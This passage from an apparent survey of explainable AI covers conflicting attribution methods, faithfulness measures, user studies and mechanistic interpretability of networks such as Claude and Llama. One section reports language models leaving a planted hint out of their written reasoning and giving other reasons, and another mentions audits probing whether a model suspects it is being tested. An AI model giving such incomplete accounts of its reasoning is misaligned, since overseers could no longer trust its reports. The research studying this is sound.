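Studies from before 2025 established that such conflicts are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against refusing the loan.

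Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words appeared at the same position in both lists. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked large patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which alter the input and measure how the output changes, ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Two methods that use gradients to rank pixels had a correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were essentially unrelated.

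In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 data scientists and researchers. In 86% of responses, participants either settled the conflict with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

Some of these conflicts are probably like the one in the loan example. Nearly all the interviewees knew that the methods' numbers were not comparable, because LIME reports the weights of a simple substitute model while SHAP divides the model's output among the inputs. They still expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, but even that may be unrealistic. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that LIME and SHAP start from different assumptions, so their explanations can differ even when both are faithful. But a method can also be wrong, and comparing it with another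 method does not show which one is wrong.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already found a way to test a method on its own. A map that explains what a trained network does should change if someone scrambles the network. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once. In the other, they trained a new network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

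Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed a good deal in both tests. Maps from Guided BackProp, a popular method that produces crisp pictures, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised. The signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, no longer matched the original, but someone judging by eye could easily have missed the difference.

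Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of the failures might be due to the pictures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a sensible map might highlight it whether or not the network is trained. They designed tasks in which the trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the correct label. Guided BackProp highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed the check.

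This shows that Guided BackProp does not ignore the network altogether, but it does not explain why plain gradients changed on the original pictures when Guided BackProp did not. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods. A method can pass by responding to the network in some way without describing it correctly.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can tell someone what would happen if one input changed a little. For example, would a slightly higher income raise an applicant's chance of approval? Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions φ₁, φ₂, … add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of reference cases, called the baseline:

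φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here x is the case to explain, p is the number of inputs, and E is the average over reference cases X. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one input each, it gives each input the attribution that its function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

A positive attribution to income does not show that earning more would help an applicant, even when income is the model's only input. Suppose two models both give an approval probability of 0.2 at the baseline of no income and 0.7 at the applicant's income. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for both. But the first model's probability is still rising at her income, while the second's peaked slightly below it and is falling there.

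The theorem extends this to many inputs. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether the model is rising or falling. If the specificity is the chance of recognising a rising model and the sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind, then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat the coin. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the small range of changes in question, and that the possible models include functions made by joining straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. These assumptions allow the proof to change a model's behaviour far from the applicant so that the attribution takes any desired value, while the model's behaviour near her stays the same.

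A worst-case guarantee may matter little if the worst-case models never occur, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at detecting whether the output depended on the input. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

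The result has exceptions, since attributions are reliable for linear models and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For precise questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding the answer directly by changing the input and running the model many times. Each problem's share of the refusal is still one half, as the Shapley value states, but the theorem is a reason not to use that share to predict what a change would do.

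### Ranking the measures against each other

Explanation methods often conflict, and so do the measures used to judge their quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes earlier work by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness measures correlate weakly with each other and that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, cites LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that tried 17 methods and 20 measures in 7,560 combinations and also found that conflicting measures made the rankings unreliable.

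Some of the conflict comes from settings that seem minor. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of what replaces missing pixels can substantially change which attribution method gets the best deletion and insertion scores. Researchers can also rarely check a score against a known right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that without one, the usual measures give only a rough idea of how methods compare.

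A newer measure turns each explanation into a small model and tests how well that model predicts the original network's outputs on new cases. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) used it to rank four explanation methods, and compared the ranking with one from an established measure, faithfulness correlation. Over 1,040 comparisons, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.452. With four methods, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that the best method on one measure comes third on the other. The new measure can also distinguish cases where the explanation is poor from cases where no sum of separate contributions could describe the model well. The bank's either-or model is an example of the latter, because the effect of a missed payment depends on whether the applicant also has large debts.

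The most detailed recent comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It applied 13 explanation methods and 17 measures to eight datasets and four models that read scanned documents such as forms and receipts. Five of the faithfulness measures agreed strongly on how to rank the methods, and another agreed moderately. Two others, monotonicity and infidelity, did not correlate with any of the rest. Monotonicity gives only 0 or 1, and it was nearly always 0 because a little noise was enough to make an explanation fail. Infidelity gave almost the same score to nearly every method.

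The agreement is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because the measures that agree mostly work by replacing parts of the input and observing the output, and in this study they all used the same replacements. The best method overall was occlusion, which explains a model by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Because occlusion works much like these measures, it is likely to do well on them.

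High-scoring methods also gave conflicting results about the same model. Saifullah and colleagues used three of the best-scoring methods to test whether the model LayoutLMv3 classifies documents mainly by their text or by their appearance. On one large collection, up to 80% of the features ranked most important by raw attention, which uses the network's own attention weights, were in the image. Occlusion also assigned more importance to the image, with a moderate role for text, while integrated gradients assigned more to the text. An engineer deciding whether the model would cope with a new page design could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the method used.

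### Why faithfulness measures conflict

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat faithfulness as a single requirement, that an explanation's claim about the model be accurate. They argue that criteria for faithfulness disagree because this requirement is incompletely specified, since explanations seldom state exactly what they claim. For example, "the missed payment" could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment, or that the missed payment was enough for it.

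A slightly larger version of the loan example shows how two sound measures can then rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the model adds 0.6 to a risk score if the applicant has missed a payment or has large debts (or both), and another 0.2 if she has recently moved house. She has done all three, so her score is 0.8. The bank considers two one-reason explanations:

| | Fall in score if this is removed | Score if only this remains |
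|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0 | 0.6 |
| Recent move | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the stated reason is removed, and by this measure the move is the better explanation. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the stated reason is kept, and by this measure the missed payment is better. The two measures disagree even though neither contains an error.

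Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in a common form defined by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. They argue that the measures differ mainly in these choices, and that the choices should depend on how the explanation will be used.

Their test case is American credit law, which requires a lender that refuses credit to state the "principal reasons". Official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons with a Shapley calculation, which divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference customer among groups of related inputs. The lender's notice then names the groups with the largest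 shares.

In the first loan example, this procedure would give the missed payment and the debts equal shares. A notice with room for only one of them would be accurate in that the stated problem was enough for a refusal. But the notices are also meant to help people improve their applications, and an applicant who fixed only the stated problem would be refused again. The law's purposes therefore narrow the choice of measure, although Shanklin and colleagues find that they do not fully determine it.

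### What people gain from explanations

A measure could be useful despite these conflicts if it predicted what people get from an explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested this for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for the system's output to change. It compared seven computed measures with people's ratings of the same explanations. Individual measures correlated only weakly with the ratings, and the correlations varied widely between datasets. On one dataset, no measure correlated significantly with any rating.

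Ratings are also an uncertain guide to what people learn. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, December 2025) reported an experiment with 189 people in three groups of 63. Participants were asked to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long the person will live and on any spouse's benefits.

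Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group got no explanations. A second got empty ones, such as a statement that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual. The third got what Shymanski and colleagues call actionable explanations, for example that this person will live a long time and so should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten more cases without help.

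| Explanations | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable explanations did significantly better than the empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanations, about four months per answer, was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073). On a second measure, the bonus money earned for accurate answers, the actionable group did significantly better than both other groups. The type of explanation accounted for only about 5 or 6% of the variation in people's results.

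People who got empty explanations and people who got useful ones rated their satisfaction with the AI agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, so a company could not have used this rating to tell which explanations worked. People who were more satisfied with the practice session tended to make smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.39), but they gave this rating after seeing their test results, so it may partly reflect how well they knew they had done.

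The experiment is better evidence of what a good explanation can do than of how well current methods produce one. The right answers came from an ordinary pension calculator and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so nobody had to work out what a neural network was doing.

Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised people's trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did. They also cite Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that neither people's opinions nor tests of their understanding reliably predict how well they will make decisions with an AI system's help. Krishna and colleagues mention a study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes.

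Such results are hard to combine because researchers measure different things. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies of working AI systems and found no consensus on how to evaluate explanations, though most research of this kind measures understanding, trust or performance. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on user studies and used five dimensions to describe how researchers define explainability and six to describe how they measure it. A hospital that wants its doctors to make fewer mistakes would learn little from a study that measured only their trust.

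### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Like their other explanations, these accounts can leave out what influenced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B the first time and C the second, the note probably changed its answer, and researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Models sometimes leave the note out and give other reasons for the new answer.

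Calculating how often a model fails to disclose a hint requires accounting for answers that may have changed by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions, and that repeating the questions without a hint shows that about 8 of these switches would have happened anyway. The hint then caused about 32 switches. If the model mentions the hint in 12 of its explanations, all for switches the hint caused, the disclosure rate is about 38%. Dividing by all 40 switches would give 30%.

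Omitting the hint is good evidence that an account is incomplete, but mentioning it does not show that the rest is faithful. The test also covers only influences that researchers think to plant.

### How researchers and practitioners check explanations

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that researchers have produced explanation methods faster than they have worked out what the methods are for. They surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve, and only 11% included a user study.

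A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Such errors hardly affect the finding that most papers propose new methods, but they matter for the low figures. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in ten, the figure for formal definitions would be about 10% even if no paper had one. The model could also wrongly answer "no", and it may make fewer errors on a question as simple as whether a paper includes a user study. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

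Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen of them (44.1%) said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem. Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and only four had run a user study. Twenty-six said the explanations had helped moderately or a lot. These reports are weak evidence, because the participants in the pension experiment were just as satisfied with explanations that taught them nothing. The explanations may well have helped, though, since one that leads an engineer to a bug is useful even if nobody has measured its quality.

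### One scale or several

Two measures of the same quality can disagree because one of them is faulty. Monotonicity, which nearly every explanation of the document models failed, appears to be a faulty measure. Other measures in the same study agreed with each other, which suggests that researchers can consistently measure something narrower than explainability, namely how well a ranking of inputs matches the effect of removing them.

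In the loan examples, however, no improvement in the measures would make the scores agree. Removing the missed payment leaves the risk score unchanged, yet the missed payment alone is enough to produce most of that score. Because both are true, a single figure for faithfulness would have to favour one of these facts or give each a weight. The bank faced a similar choice when it weighed faithfulness against comprehension, but here both considerations concern faithfulness.

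This is strong evidence against a universal scale, but a small number of scales might still cover most uses. Testing that would require something like the table that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, with people's performance on real tasks in every cell. Recent benchmarks mostly compare computed scores instead.

A scale of explanation quality is easier to justify when it serves one purpose. If a refusal notice is supposed to help people get a loan, the bank could rank possible notices by how often fixing the problems they list would lead to approval. It could check this by making those fixes in past applications and rerunning the model.

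## How much of a trained network has been explained from the inside?

A bank can test a refusal notice by changing the inputs and rerunning its model, without looking inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens between the input and the output. Researchers usually work in four steps, which the ship classifier can illustrate.

A researcher first looks for features, the properties of the input that parts of the network respond to. She might collect the photographs that most strongly activate one neuron. (A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes, and its activation is its value for a given input.) Suppose she finds one neuron that responds to hulls and another that responds to open water. She then follows the weights from these neurons to the score for "ship", which gives her a candidate circuit. She predicts that holding the water neuron at zero should lower the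 score for a ship at sea but not for a ship in dry dock, and she tests this by making the change and running the network on a photograph of each.

The dry dock makes this a much better test. A lower score at sea would be weak evidence by itself, because disabling neurons often lowers some score.

### Addition around a circle

The most complete explanations are of very small networks with a single task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two whole numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

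By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers as positions on a circle. It turns a number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2πk/113. The frequency, k, is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network computes the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

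cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These give the position of the sum on the circle. For every possible answer *c*, the network then computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. If k = 14, for example, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of that size almost complete a turn of the circle. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds the cosines for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

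The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A formula with one coefficient for each of the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's cut the loss on new pairs by about four-fifths.

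The network memorised its training pairs early on, then much later started quite suddenly to get new pairs right. Nanda and colleagues used the explanation to track the five frequencies separately, and found that the circular method had been developing steadily before the jump, although test scores hadn't shown it.

So at least one trained network has a short and very nearly complete explanation. This is only weak evidence against the view that large networks have no such explanation, because modular addition can be described in one line, and the argument from complexity is about tasks with no such short description. Arithmetic in a language model is a better test because the task is still simple but the network also has to do many other things.

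### Arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method, like the column addition children learn, or by recalling sums from their training data. They studied four models with between 6 billion and 70 billion parameters, and gave the most detail on Llama3-8B.

To find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic, the researchers gave it a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output for a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They found that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where blocks of neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. The circuit made up of these components had a faithfulness score of 0.96, meaning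 it kept 96% of the model's performance on problems the model had got right.

Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to get the right answers, for a total of 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each of the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons against the two numbers in the problem and saw recognisable patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. A program classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons as implementing rules of thumb like these.

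Rough rules can give an exact answer if enough of them overlap. Suppose a network calculates 226 − 68 using three rules. One favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 140 to 165, and the third favours answers that end in 8. Only the correct answer, 158, satisfies all three.

To test the account, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. They found that it did not fall further because some neurons do not respond to every problem their rule should cover, and because other rules still favour the right answer. Disabling neurons from several of the rules relevant to a problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from irrelevant rules.

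The account explains the model's mistakes less well. The 50 problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than 50 it got right, contrary to Nikankin and colleagues' hypothesis that the model might fail on problems that too few rules covered. The rules gave the right answer slightly less total support on the failed problems, but this is a fairly weak explanation of the failures.

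The classification is also approximate. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by eye, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers (the threshold was 0.6). Llama3-8B also processes any number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and they note that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

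These models probably do arithmetic with many overlapping rules of thumb, but a description that could predict each answer would have to cover thousands of neurons. The complexity argument does not fully explain why that description is so long, since exact arithmetic has a short one. Training seems to have produced a long method for a simple task, so even when a task can be described briefly, the network that performs it may not be.

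### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in language models are harder to describe than these because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call them polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons.

Two neurons can represent three concepts. The two activations serve as coordinates on a plane, and each concept is an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. The reading for a concept is found by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the concept's arrow and adding the products. If only one concept is present, its reading is 1 and the others are −0.5. If two are present, their readings are 0.5 and the absent one's is −1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and every reading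 is zero, so the scheme works only when few concepts occur together. Someone looking at one neuron at a time would see it respond to a mixture of concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It approximates the activations *h* in a layer as a sum of learned patterns:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the pattern for one feature, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. There are usually many more features than neurons, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any given input. A common way to achieve this is to train the autoencoder to minimise

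‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

where ĥ is the approximation and λ sets how heavily the training penalises using many features at once. Nothing in this formula makes the features meaningful to people. Someone, or another AI model, has to look at the texts that activate each one and decide what to call it.

### Circuit tracing

In March 2025, Anthropic used a related tool to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's blocks of neurons with 30 million learned features that approximate what the blocks do. For each prompt, they then drew a graph of how the active features affected each other and the output. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. The approximation is imperfect, so the graph includes "error nodes" for whatever the features miss.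 The graph also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why information moved from one word to another.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". To test whether the model used this path or had just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that its original answer depended on an intermediate step for the state. The graph also included a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both.

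The graph for 36 + 59 resembles the overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. One path estimated the sum as near 92. Another computed the final digit, 5, from the last digits, 6 and 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts with no visible sum. In one, the model was predicting the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume numbers rise by one a year, so adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected from their explanation of what the features do in visible sums.

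Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough figure for prompts they chose themselves, so it does not show that researchers can explain a quarter of what the model does. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and that they heavily simplified their diagrams by hand.

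Some of their tests are also weaker than they look. When they intervene, they hold features at chosen values up to a certain layer. Direct effects before that layer then match the graph automatically, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

### Networks trained to be easier to read

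Researchers can also train a network with less tangled workings. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, compared such models with ordinary, "dense" ones that predicted text about equally well. On a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Each circuit could do its task alone, and removing it severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

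*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. These are hard to interpret in an ordinary network partly because each weight takes part in many circuits and does something different in each. In the sparse models, the zero weights need no explanation, and a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models.

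This resembles Rudin's advice to build readable models from the start, and it has a similar drawback, since the sparse models are worse at modelling language than ordinary ones. This approach also explains specially trained networks, whereas most people want explanations of the models they already use. The OpenAI researchers try to address this with "bridges", linear maps between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse one trained alongside it. Researchers could then study the dense model's behaviour in the sparse model, but the result would depend on how accurate the mapping was.

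### Turning internal states into text

Anthropic's more recent work includes a method that skips features and circuits and describes a model's activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single point in a text and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, and the researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

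FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The method scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was preparing to release when it first used the method in an audit.

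The two copies could have developed a private code that recovered the activations well but meant nothing to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. None of these changes reduced the score by much, so most of the useful information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour. The circuit-tracing study had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line of a couplet, and the new method suggested that Opus 4.6 did something similar. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line. The rhyme changed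 as intended about half the time, though some of the lines were strange.

The researchers point out that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. In a better test, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became more common, even though the edit did not name any number to choose. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

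The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, and when they recur in the descriptions of several nearby words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims they could check against the text. They had no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as whether these claims become rarer when a test is more realistic.

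Even an accurate description of what the activations represent at one point would leave out much of what a circuit explains, including how the model computed them and what it does with them next. Some information may also be hard to put into words. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, a July 2026 paper found that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, and a much larger volume of automatic processing. If that is right, a verbaliser that began as a copy of Claude might miss much of this automatic processing, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not found this to be a barrier so far.

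### A dispute about superposition

Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing both assume that neurons are a poor place to start. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, challenged this assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata argues that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

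Cammarata attributes much of InceptionV1's apparent disorder to its design and to weak research tools. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a network with the same size and training data but later design improvements. He also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

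According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata may disagree less than it appears from these figures, because someone could know what most neurons respond to and still have almost no idea how billions of connections combine them into an answer.

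The claim about the V shape is at least easy to test. The neuron should respond to a plain V on a blank background, and it should respond less to cats and cars after the V is edited out. If most polysemantic neurons passed tests like these, researchers would need sparse autoencoders less, though they would still have to find the circuits.

### Several explanations for one network

Even when a circuit passes every test that researchers set for it, other circuits may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for these alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two true-or-false inputs is true.

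XOR is a useful test because a network could compute it in different ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check for "only A" and "only B" and accept either:

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

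The final column is the same by either route, so only the intermediate values can show which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In one, they looked for circuits first. They ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. The circuits had about 536 interpretations each on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

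In the other strategy, the researchers started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where the intermediate values behaved as one of the algorithms required. They tested for this with interchange interventions, which move an internal value from one run to another. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the other strategy. No network's circuits had exactly one interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

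These totals overstate how much the explanations differ in substance. A circuit with one unnecessary connection counts separately from the same circuit without it, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. The circuit-first search also did not cover the rest of the network. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 would probably eliminate some of the 85 circuits, because it compares the effects of the same damage on the circuit and on the whole model.

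A network sometimes also uses more than one algorithm for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier research on modular addition in which some networks learned a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues found, and some used several methods in parallel. The right explanation of a network that uses several methods would include all of them.

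#### What might restore a unique answer

Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They think stricter rules about causes are more promising. These would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also suggest requiring several independent kinds of evidence.

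The number of explanations also depends on what a network is trained to do. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, with no clear change beyond four. A network that computes more functions has less spare capacity, and so perhaps fewer redundant ways of reaching the same answer. Large language models perform many tasks, so they could have fewer rival explanations than toy networks of similar flexibility, but nobody can search them exhaustively to find out.

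Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, and use whichever is more convenient. The two start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants an explanation only to predict or control a network could also choose the most convenient one. But the results are a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's belief that each network has a unique ideal explanation. One might still exist, but researchers could not assume they had found it just because their explanation passed the current tests.

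### Full understanding or useful interventions

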